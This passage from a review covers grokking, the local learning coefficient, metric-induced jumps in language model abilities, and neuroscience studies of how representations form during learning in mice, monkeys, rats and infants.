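Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer learns when it groks addition modulo 113. The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock. The network converts the number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b and then combines the two using

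cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c). This is highest when c is the correct remainder, because moving 113 steps brings the angle back to where it was.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores only 1.4. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70 percent.

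Nanda and colleagues used this result to define two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change before its performance does. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the clock algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with only those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the clock algorithm. Together, the measures divide training into three phases.

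| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The clock algorithm formed over about 8,000 epochs in which performance on new pairs barely changed. That performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

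Computing either measure requires the five frequencies, which researchers can learn only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. The review adds that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking apply to the training of large language models.

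### Why generalisation comes late

Many recent theories explain grokking as late feature learning. In these theories, the network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, and only learns features that generalise when it later shifts to the rich regime. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof by Lyu and others that this shift occurs sharply in a broad class of networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay.

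An older explanation concerns the overall size of the weights, called their norm. According to *Omnigrok* (2022), networks with large weights easily find solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights to a size at which the network generalises. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The generalising circuit forms more slowly but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on a much smaller dataset.

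Evidence is mixed on whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' division network did. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that grokked modular addition without weight decay, even as their weights grew. Grokking therefore doesn't always require shrinking weights, though the weight norm may still affect its timing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports experiments that held the norm at different fixed levels during training, and concludes that the norm controls the delay before generalisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which generalisation can come late without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

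A survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, cited in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), found that support for the various explanations of grokking differs between tasks, architectures and training settings. A delayed jump in performance is therefore weak evidence on its own for any one cause.

Representations also keep changing after the jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the network's input layer, which is roughly the number of dimensions it uses to represent the numbers. The rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalised. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weights had nearly the same rank at the jump, 46 and 48, but after long training their ranks were 42 and 12. The network with rank 42 never fully generalised. Truong also cites networks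 whose test accuracy later fell to chance while their training accuracy stayed perfect.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, can reveal stages of training without requiring researchers to know the algorithm the network eventually learns. It describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains the definition using the volume V(ε) of weight settings near a local minimum w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

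Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is u² alone, v can take any value, so the settings form a strip of width 2√ε and λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. A lower λ therefore indicates a simpler solution, with fewer constraints on the weights. Doubling a unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights changes the norm but not λ.

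The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which describes how an ideal Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. With n training examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 10 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until n reaches about 9,100, where 0.01n = 10 ln n, and then switches to the complex one. This gives a theoretical reason to expect learning in stages.

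Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the estimate

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E is an average over the settings w that a random walk visits near w*. Each step of the walk follows the gradient towards lower loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. The constant nβ sets how strongly the loss restricts the walk. If nβ is 30 and the average loss along the walk is 0.5 higher than at w*, the estimate is 15.

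The estimate depends on the settings of the walk, so researchers should use the same settings at every checkpoint. The definition also requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is generally not at one. Changes in the estimate across checkpoints are therefore easier to interpret than its exact values.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and others used the LLC to identify in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, some with gaps. Heads that attend to the preceding token began to form in the third stage, followed by induction heads in the fourth. The researchers could not determine the main change in the fifth stage, so the LLC may have detected either a structure they didn't know to look for or a change of little importance.

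Researchers have since extended the method. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites a refined version that tracks how attention heads specialise during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from reward, and predicts that they move in stages from simple strategies that perform poorly to more complex ones that perform better. In *Patterning* (2026), λ indicates which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner would favour.

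The main theoretical gap is that a training run follows a single path through the space of weights, whereas a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over the whole space. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that most sudden changes in training correspond to transitions in the Bayesian theory. In a later review of their proposal, Vanessa Kosoy called the connection between the two kinds of learning a missing piece. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, said that in the team's limited early experience the LLC signalled a transition before performance did. Using it to predict a transition before it begins is harder, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

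### Scores that create jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed how a score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

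| Each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising p from 50 to 70 percent adds less than 3 points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 32. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At p = 60 percent, a model is more likely than not to get all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, so it seems to have no ability.

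Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original measure. Over 92 percent of the sudden abilities that others had reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. The study compared finished models, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints from a single model's training.

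Some jumps in performance remain even when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On all the measures, performance began to improve only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. In grokking, the loss on new examples also drops sharply, even though it is a continuous measure.

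Even a continuous measure can jump without any single component changing suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp change in performance.

### Averages that hide jumps

Averaging over random seeds can have the opposite effect, making sudden transitions look gradual. Suppose ten networks each jump from 0 to 100 percent, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on. Their average rises by 10 points every 1,000 steps. At step 5,000 it is 50 percent, although every network scores either 0 or 100. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this combination of a gradual average and scores that cluster at two levels. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting each run separately or by aligning the runs at their transitions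 before averaging.

Averaging the loss over examples hides sudden improvements within a single training run. When Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention in BERT, the model suddenly got better at using long stretches of text, then at using shorter ones, one after another. Its total loss still fell smoothly. In their ordinary BERT model, these improvements seemed to happen at the same time, possibly because the checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training.

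Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. It divides the change in loss on each example among different directions of movement in the space of weights. The contribution of a direction b is roughly

(slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

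plus a correction for curvature. If one direction contributes −0.20 and another +0.15, the example's loss falls by only 0.05, so a large change in each direction looks like almost none. The researchers chose directions in which the training loss curved most strongly. For each direction, they then grouped the examples whose contributions changed at similar times.

The researchers first tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51 percent of any group. When they used POLCA, one group was 97 percent carries, even though the method had no information about carrying. In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the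 first clause of a sentence.

The evidence that these skills appear suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and call it hidden if, on average across a group, this point comes after the total loss has levelled off. By this definition, 36 percent of the POLCA groups in the addition task had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a gentle curve has a point where it bends most, so this method dates a change without measuring how abrupt it was. POLCA also needs closely spaced checkpoints. In the addition task, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

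### Mice that keep learning after mastering a task

In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) asked whether an animal's representations also keep improving after its behaviour levels off. They reanalysed recordings of the mouse piriform cortex, which processes odours, from Berners-Lee and colleagues (2023). Four mice learned to lick on one side for a target odour and on the other side for all non-target odours. Each odour was a mixture of three chemicals from a set of 13, and the non-target mixtures contained none of the target's three.

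The mice mastered the task in eight days, reaching up to 90 percent accuracy, and then continued with it for another 18 days. The recordings come from this second period, called overtraining. Afterwards the mice received harder test odours that shared one chemical with the target. Mice with more overtraining tended to do better on them.

Behaviour stayed flat during overtraining, but neural responses to target and non-target odours moved further apart. A decoder retrained on each day's recordings became more accurate. The margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest responses, also grew.

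Let φ(xᵢ) be the neural response on trial i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the target odour and −1 for any other. The best boundary comes from the smallest weights w that satisfy yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every trial, and the margin is 1/‖w‖. For example, if a single neuron's responses, measured from the boundary, are 0.5 for the target and −0.5 for the others, the smallest possible w is 2 and the margin is 0.5. If the responses move to 1 and −1, w falls to 1 and the margin doubles. The decoder classifies every trial correctly in both cases, but after the change a new odour can differ more from the familiar ones before the decoder misclassifies it. Because single trials are noisy, Kumar and colleagues averaged the distances from the boundary over the closest 1 percent of trials, and separately over the closest 5 percent.

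The researchers reproduced this pattern in a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were random mixtures of the chemical signals, roughly like the inputs that piriform cortex receives. The network learned to distinguish one target from 200 other odours. The researchers held back from training 20 test odours that shared a chemical with the target. The training loss had levelled off at a low value by epoch 1,000. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the margin kept growing and accuracy on the test odours rose abruptly.

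The network kept learning because its loss penalises uncertainty as well as mistakes. A correct answer given with 90 percent confidence still has a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.01 at 99 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a brain might get a similar signal from its own uncertainty, from occasional mistakes or from the energy that neural activity uses.

They also offer an explanation of the overtraining reversal effect, in which animals that have overtrained on a task adapt faster when the experimenter swaps the correct responses. If overtraining improves the features that distinguish the odours, the animal can keep those features and change only how it reads them out. In the mathematical version, the error on the reversed task after time t is

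yᵀ exp(−2Kt) y,

where y lists the correct labels and K is the table of similarities between the hidden responses. The better K matches the labels, the faster the error falls.

This explanation has gaps. The formula assumes that the readout starts from zero, but an overtrained animal starts with a strong habit of giving the old response. The simulation compared a trained network with a random one, so it did not isolate the effect of extra training after the task has been mastered. Psychologists also disagree about how general the reversal effect is across species and tasks.

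The neural evidence is limited too. The recordings contain only about 15 neurons a day, and not the same ones each day, so the results may depend on which neurons were recorded. With about 200 trials a day, the closest 1 percent is only two trials. In one mouse, the separation between the two classes of odour decreased slightly. Kumar and colleagues left out another mouse's last few days because decoding had fallen far below chance while the mouse still performed well. Berners-Lee and colleagues had kept those days.

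The mice also had to lick on different sides for target and non-target odours, and the analysis used spikes from the last half-second of the period in which the mice could respond. Greater separation could therefore partly reflect movement or expectation of reward. Because the reanalysis is observational, it cannot show that the neural changes caused the better performance on the test odours.

The comparison with grokking is even looser, because the mice encountered no test odours during training or overtraining. The data therefore cannot show when the mice became able to classify these odours, or whether that ability appeared suddenly. It is also impossible to tell whether learning began in the lazy regime, because there are no recordings from the first eight days. Kumar and colleagues propose recording hundreds of neurons from the start of training and including a few test odours among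 each day's 200 trials, too few for the mice to learn much from them.

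## How representations form in developing and learning brains

The recordings from overtrained mice do not cover the days when the animals learned their task. Other recent experiments have recorded neural activity from the first session of a task, in one case from thousands of neurons at once, so they can show how a representation forms.

### Places that look alike

The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, and many of its neurons fire only when an animal is in a particular place. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) imaged the hippocampal subregion CA1 in 11 mice. They recorded an average of 4,682 neurons per session and could follow almost 4,000 of them across sessions. The mice trained for an hour a day, over about nine sessions on average.

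Mice ran through a virtual corridor that came in two versions. Water was available in the first of two reward zones in the "near" version and in the second in the "far" version. A pattern on the wall early in the corridor showed which version it was. Everything else looked the same in both, including the reward zones and four stretches of plain grey wall. To lick only in the correct zone, a mouse had to learn what the pattern meant and remember it after running past. At first the mice licked everywhere. Next they licked in both reward zones, then they learned to stop after receiving water, and finally they licked only in the correct zone.

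Neural activity also changed in a typical order. In most mice, the four grey stretches evoked moderately similar activity in the first session but much less similar activity by the third. Activity at matching places in the two versions then diverged, generally just before the second reward zone and later just before the first. This is possibly because a mouse approaching the second zone can tell the versions apart by whether it has just received water, while a mouse approaching the first has only its memory of the pattern. At the start of the corridor, where a mouse cannot yet know which version it is in, activity in the two versions became more alike.

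By the end of training, places that looked the same but had different meanings evoked almost uncorrelated, or orthogonal, activity. Single neurons had become more selective. Some that had responded in several grey stretches now responded in only one, and others came to fire in only one version of the corridor. This was the average pattern, but some mice had strongly distinct codes for the two versions from the beginning.

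Sun and colleagues then tested which models go through the same stages when learning the same sequences. The clone-structured causal graph was the most successful. It has 100 hidden states, or clones, for each kind of sensory input, and learning changes only the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another. For example, a grey wall might sometimes lead to a reward zone and sometimes to the end of the corridor. The model predicts better if it uses a different clone for each wall, because each clone can then have its own successor.

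| Model | Matches the mice after training | Matches the order of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network with softmax units | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with Hebbian learning | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with ordinary units | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM (another recurrent design) or transformer | Only if training explicitly rewards orthogonal codes | Not applicable |

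In both the softmax and the spiking network, units compete, so strong activity in some suppresses the others. The ordinary recurrent networks predicted the next input accurately without separating the places. They could do this because a readout can ignore most of the activity. For example, the patterns (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.93, but a readout that uses only the last two units distinguishes them perfectly.

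Recordings from expert mice alone could not have ruled out the softmax and spiking networks. In these models, activity before the first reward zone often diverged no later than activity before the second. The result supports the idea that the hippocampus infers hidden states from sequences, but it does not show how synapses change. The clone model learns by a statistical procedure called expectation maximisation, and Sun and colleagues leave open which biological rule could have the same effect.

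Mice could also reuse what they had learned. When the researchers replaced the wall patterns with new ones, three trained mice reached a high score in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original patterns. Their neural activity closely matched their earlier activity everywhere except where the new patterns appeared.

### Changes in visual cortex without reward

All 11 of these mice received rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether rewards were necessary for the changes. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) tested this in visual cortex, using 89 recordings from 19 mice. Each recording covered between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons in V1 and the visual areas around it. One group ran through two virtual corridors with different wall textures, such as leaves and circles, and received water in only one. After about two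 weeks, these mice licked selectively in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time without water, and a third saw only striped gratings.

For each neuron, the researchers calculated

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁/2 + σ₂/2),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity in each corridor. A neuron with means of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 scores 0.5. The team counted neurons as selective if they scored at least 0.3 in either direction.

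After training, the medial visual areas contained more selective neurons in both the rewarded and the unrewarded mice, but not in the mice that saw gratings. The researchers then introduced a different section of the leaf photograph, which was never followed by water. The rewarded mice licked to it at first but stopped after further training. Meanwhile, the neural response to the new section became orthogonal to the difference between the responses to leaves and circles. This also happened in the unrewarded mice, which had no reason to treat the two leaf patterns differently.

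The anterior visual areas were the main exception. In rewarded mice only, some neurons there became increasingly active as the mouse ran through the rewarded corridor, then fell silent when the water came. This activity began several seconds before the first lick, so it probably reflected an expectation of reward.

The neural changes that occur without reward may speed up later learning. In a separate experiment with 23 mice, some first spent ten days running through the textured corridors without reward. These mice could tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water. Mice that had seen gratings or had no such experience could not, although all groups did well after five days. The researchers did not record neurons in these mice, so the evidence linking the neural changes to faster learning is indirect.

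Studies of V1 have reported different effects of learning. Zhong and colleagues found little change in the overall share of selective neurons, whereas Henschke, Dylda and colleagues reported stronger coding of rewarded stimuli in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020). Corbo and colleagues found more compact response clouds in trained mice. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in task or measurement may explain the disagreement. Their own data support the measurement explanation. In V1, the response to the new leaf pattern shifted relative to the other responses even though the number of selective neurons barely changed, so counting neurons above a threshold can miss a change in geometry.

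### Cats and dogs in monkey temporal cortex

TEO and TE are neighbouring areas of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. TEO comes one step earlier in the visual pathway. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, recorded from both areas while two monkeys learned to sort blended pictures into cat-like and dog-like ones. The recordings covered 131 neurons in TE and 164 in TEO over nine days in one monkey, and 433 in TE and 312 in TEO over five days in the other.

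To test whether a population had a general code for the two categories, they trained a decoder on blends of some cat–dog pairs and tested it on blends of other pairs. At first, the decoder was more accurate with activity from TEO than from TE. Its accuracy then rose steadily in TE but not in TEO, and by the last days it was higher in TE. In TE, responses to cats and dogs became less alike. Responses to different cats became more alike in both monkeys, and responses to different dogs became more alike in one. Decoding accuracy in TE also predicted the monkeys' scores from day to day, and adding TEO did not improve the prediction.

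An area that does not change during learning can still contribute to the task. According to Wang and colleagues, removing either area mildly impairs categorisation, while removing both causes a severe and lasting impairment. The stronger category signal in TE may partly reflect reward, because it came mainly from larger responses to dog-like pictures, and one of the monkeys could earn a reward only on dog trials.

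Earlier recordings by Shimizu and colleagues showed a similar difference between the areas, with TE encoding category learning more strongly than TEO (described in Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*). The timing of the responses suggested that TE received feedback from other brain areas, so the change in TE may have originated elsewhere.

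### From many distinctions to one in prefrontal cortex

In prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour according to current goals, learning can remove distinctions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from two macaques, beginning with their first session on a new task. The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so they sampled new neurons each time, 376 in all over about five weeks. On each trial, a monkey saw blue or green, then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond brought a reward, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted it, a relationship known as exclusive-or (XOR). The shapes could also be wide or narrow, but width never affected the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point. They increasingly broke off unrewarded trials, which showed that they were learning.

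Early in learning, decoders could read colour, shape and the rewarded combination from the neurons. Later, colour, shape and width were harder to decode, while the rewarded combination was as easy to decode as before. Dimensionality was measured using the eight possible combinations of colour, shape and width, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The measure is the average accuracy of decoders trained to make each division. If the neurons' activity patterns for the eight combinations are independent and free of noise, the average is 100 percent. If the neurons encode only whether a reward is coming, one division can be decoded perfectly, 16 with 75 percent accuracy and 18 at chance, for an average of 63 percent. In the monkeys, the average fell significantly between the first and last quarters of learning.

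The monkeys then learned a second pair of colours with the same meanings. As the two pairs came to share a code for context, the neurons' shape preferences also became more similar across the pairs, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.48. The code for the rewarded combination carried over from the start, possibly because it partly reflected expected reward. Expected reward does not explain the shared code for context, because the researchers measured that code before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the outcome.

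Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, offer an explanation for the loss of irrelevant information. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units on the same task to minimise

task error + (λ/2) × (sum of squared firing rates),

where λ sets the cost of activity. With little noise and a low cost, the networks represented everything, including width. With moderate noise and a moderate cost, they represented irrelevant information only weakly. Both kinds of network performed well, so the task alone does not determine which code forms. The prefrontal recordings changed in the direction of the second kind. This supports the explanation but does not replicate the experimental result, because Stroud and colleagues used the same 376 neurons.

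Other prefrontal studies have linked higher dimensionality to learning or good performance. In *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020) recorded prefrontal activity with 768 electrodes while monkeys learned which of two options brought more reward. Dimensionality across blocks of trials was higher when each block introduced a new pair of objects than when the monkeys chose between actions. In the object blocks, activity patterns differed more from one block to the next, which would add dimensions even if the code within each block were simple.

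Differences in training may also explain some of the disagreement. The monkeys in the XOR experiment worked on the whole task from the first day, and width was always irrelevant. In many other experiments, monkeys learn a task in parts or switch between rules, so information that is irrelevant now may matter again later.

### Irrelevant information that returns

The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is important when the value or meaning of familiar things changes. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning*, recorded from this region while rats learned a series of problems with the same underlying structure but different odours. Activity converged on a low-dimensional code shared across problems and rats, and converged faster in later problems.

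This kind of generalisation seems to require long training. In *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states by single units*, decoders distinguished two odour sequences whose difference was irrelevant to the task more accurately in rats with less training than in fully trained controls. The rats with less training came from another study, so this comparison is weaker than one that follows the same rats through training.

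A feature that becomes hard to decode from neural activity during learning may still be stored in the brain. In *Orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously recovers latent information about outcomes upon devaluation*, Hart, Bahena and Schoenbaum (2025) trained rats on odours that predicted both which response to make and which flavour of reward would follow. Flavour did not matter for the task, and orbitofrontal activity came to represent mainly the features that did. When the rats had eaten their fill of one flavour, information about flavour returned to this activity without further training.

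Neural representations of old rules can also persist. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026) trained five rats with eight odours. Under the first rule, an odour signalled a reward if it differed from the one before. The share of neurons that distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials rose from under 5 percent to 25 percent over about ten sessions. With eight new odours, the rats reached 80 percent accuracy within one session, and the neurons continued to represent the rule.

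The researchers then changed the rule so that four particular odours always signalled a reward and the other four never did. More neurons began to respond according to the new rule, but about 5 percent still responded according to the old one long after the rats had stopped using it. Almost none did so in four control rats that had learned only the second rule. Rats with a stronger trace of the old rule learned the new one faster. In a separate experiment, inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex while rats learned the first rule slowed their later learning of the second. This suggests that orbitofrontal activity during the first stage helps rats learn the second rule, but inactivation disrupts everything the region does, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the trace.

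### A measure that falls and then rises

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, reanalysed recordings from the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex of eight rats that had learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. They trained a decoder to compress the neurons' activity into a small summary V and use it to predict the rat's position and velocity. They then calculated

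Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another and Yⁱ is the activity of neuron i. A high Ψ means that the summary predicts its own next state better than the neurons do when their separate contributions are added up.

In both regions, Ψ first fell and then rose, reaching its lowest point before the decoder's error did. It followed a similar course in artificial networks that learned to predict moving systems, where the rise accompanied better generalisation. The rat result is harder to interpret because Rajpal and Goodman describe Ψ as tracking the rats' performance but compare it with the decoder's error. The sum subtracted to calculate Ψ also grows with the number of neurons. If the summary carries 2 units of information about its next state and each neuron carries 0.3, Ψ is 0.5 with five neurons and −1 with ten. Sessions are therefore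 comparable only if the analysis uses the same number of neurons in each.

The prefrontal recordings with the second pair of colours provide clearer evidence that a representation can change direction during learning. At first, neurons mainly distinguished the new colours from the familiar ones. They then responded to a random mixture of features, and later to the relevant one.

### Visual categories in infants and children

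O'Doherty and colleagues, who found that two-month-olds already showed a distinction between animate and inanimate things, also compared regions of visual cortex in infants and adults. In the ventral areas, on the underside of the brain, the average pattern of similarities between pictures at two months correlated at 0.58 with the adult pattern. In the lateral occipital region, on the side of the brain, which also responds to objects in adults, the correlation was only 0.12 at two months and 0.30 at nine months.

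This difference seems to come from inconsistent responses in the lateral region rather than poor recordings, since signal quality there was similar to that in early visual cortex. When the researchers divided the two-month-olds into halves, the two average patterns of similarity were almost unrelated in the lateral region (0.03) but correlated at 0.74 in the ventral areas. The ventral areas can therefore represent categories before the lateral region matures. Earlier studies that measured brain activity from outside the head found a slower progression from simple features to categories, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest this may be because those signals came largely from lateral regions.

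Infants' brain activity distinguished large from small objects only weakly at two months but as strongly as in adults by nine months, while the distinction between animate and inanimate things continued to strengthen after that age. These results are averages across infants. Patterns from the same child at two and nine months were no more alike than patterns from different children, so the data cannot yet be used to trace individual development.

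Much slower changes follow. Adults have small regions that respond most strongly to one kind of thing, such as faces, places or written words. According to *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, school-age children have both these regions and category information spread across a wider area. O'Doherty and colleagues cite scans of infants that found face and place regions on the underside of the brain but not the corresponding regions on its side. They also note that in children, too, the specialised regions and the wider patterns develop differently. Face-selective regions keep growing during childhood, and a preference for written words can develop only once a child begins to read. The brain can therefore show signs of category structure at two months and still become more specialised for years afterwards.

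### Regularities and disagreements

Responses to things that differ in meaning often become more different during learning, as they did in the hippocampus and TE. This does not require a task, at least in the medial visual areas, where it also happened in the unrewarded mice that only saw the textures. An untrained comparison group therefore needs to see the same stimuli. Other responses became more alike, including those at the start of the two corridors and those to different cats, and prefrontal neurons stopped distinguishing wide shapes from narrow ones.

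Whether dimensionality rises or falls depends partly on what the animal has to work out. The mice had to tell apart places that initially looked identical, which requires additional patterns of activity. The monkeys started with colours and shapes that were easy to see, and needed only one fact about each combination. Dimensionality should therefore rise in the mice and fall in the monkeys, even if both brains learned in the same way. The studies also differ in brain region and measure, and no experiment has yet compared hippocampus and prefrontal cortex on both kinds of task with the same measure.

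Structure often exists before training, but it is not necessarily innate. Zhong and colleagues found that mice that had never seen the corridors already had distinct responses to leaves and circles, including to new sections of each photograph. Responses in TEO differed between cats and dogs before the monkeys had learned the task. These animals, like the infants, had other visual experience. O'Doherty and colleagues found that infants' responses matched those of a trained image network better than those of an untrained one, which shows that general visual learning could produce such structure, but not that it did. Zhong and colleagues also included two mice raised in complete darkness and saw no differences from the others. This hints that some of the structure or capacity to learn does not depend on early vision, but two animals are too few to confirm it.

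## Giving a model and an animal the same training

Three of the models that Sun and colleagues tested matched the mouse hippocampus after training, but only one had changed in the same order during training. A model can resemble a trained brain for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, a network that already recognises photographs may resemble the visual cortex of a monkey that has just learned eight new objects, but it may have resembled that cortex equally well before the monkey learned them. A stricter test is to give the network and the animal the same training and compare how much and in what way each changes.

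### Steps in the comparison

Researchers first choose a network to represent the animal's brain as it was before training. For an adult animal, the network should already have learned something related. They then match the network's layers to brain regions, preferably using recordings from untrained animals only, because recordings from trained animals could bias the match towards layers that already resemble the result of learning.

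Next, researchers choose one or more learning rules and train the network on the same stimuli as the animal. They keep only networks that end up performing about as well as the animal, since a network that has learned more may also have changed more. Finally, they apply the same measures of change to each brain region and the matching network layer.

A model and an animal shown the same stimuli may still learn from different experiences, because the animal decides where to look and when to give up on a trial. The comparison is cleanest when the experimenter controls what appears and for how long.

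### Eight objects in monkey temporal cortex

In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) followed these steps for inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which includes TE and TEO. Earlier studies had conflicting findings on whether IT changes when an adult monkey learns new objects. Untrained IT already carries a lot of information about objects, so the monkey might only need to learn to read out that information differently. Or IT itself might change, either a little or as much as the monkey's behaviour does.

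Three macaques learned to identify a bear, an elephant, a person, an apple, a car, a dog, a chair and a plane. An image appeared for a tenth of a second, with the object at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated background. The monkey then chose between two objects. The team measured performance as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Performance rose from 0.50 to 2.82 over training. If the monkeys made both kinds of error equally often, that would be a rise from about 60 to 92 percent correct. They already knew the rules from earlier training with other images, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the objects.

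The team then recorded from these monkeys and from three untrained ones while all the animals passively viewed new images of the same objects. For the comparisons, the team repeatedly sampled 159 recording sites per group so that each monkey contributed equally and the two groups' signals were about equally reliable.

| Measure in IT | Untrained | Trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median object selectivity of a site | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
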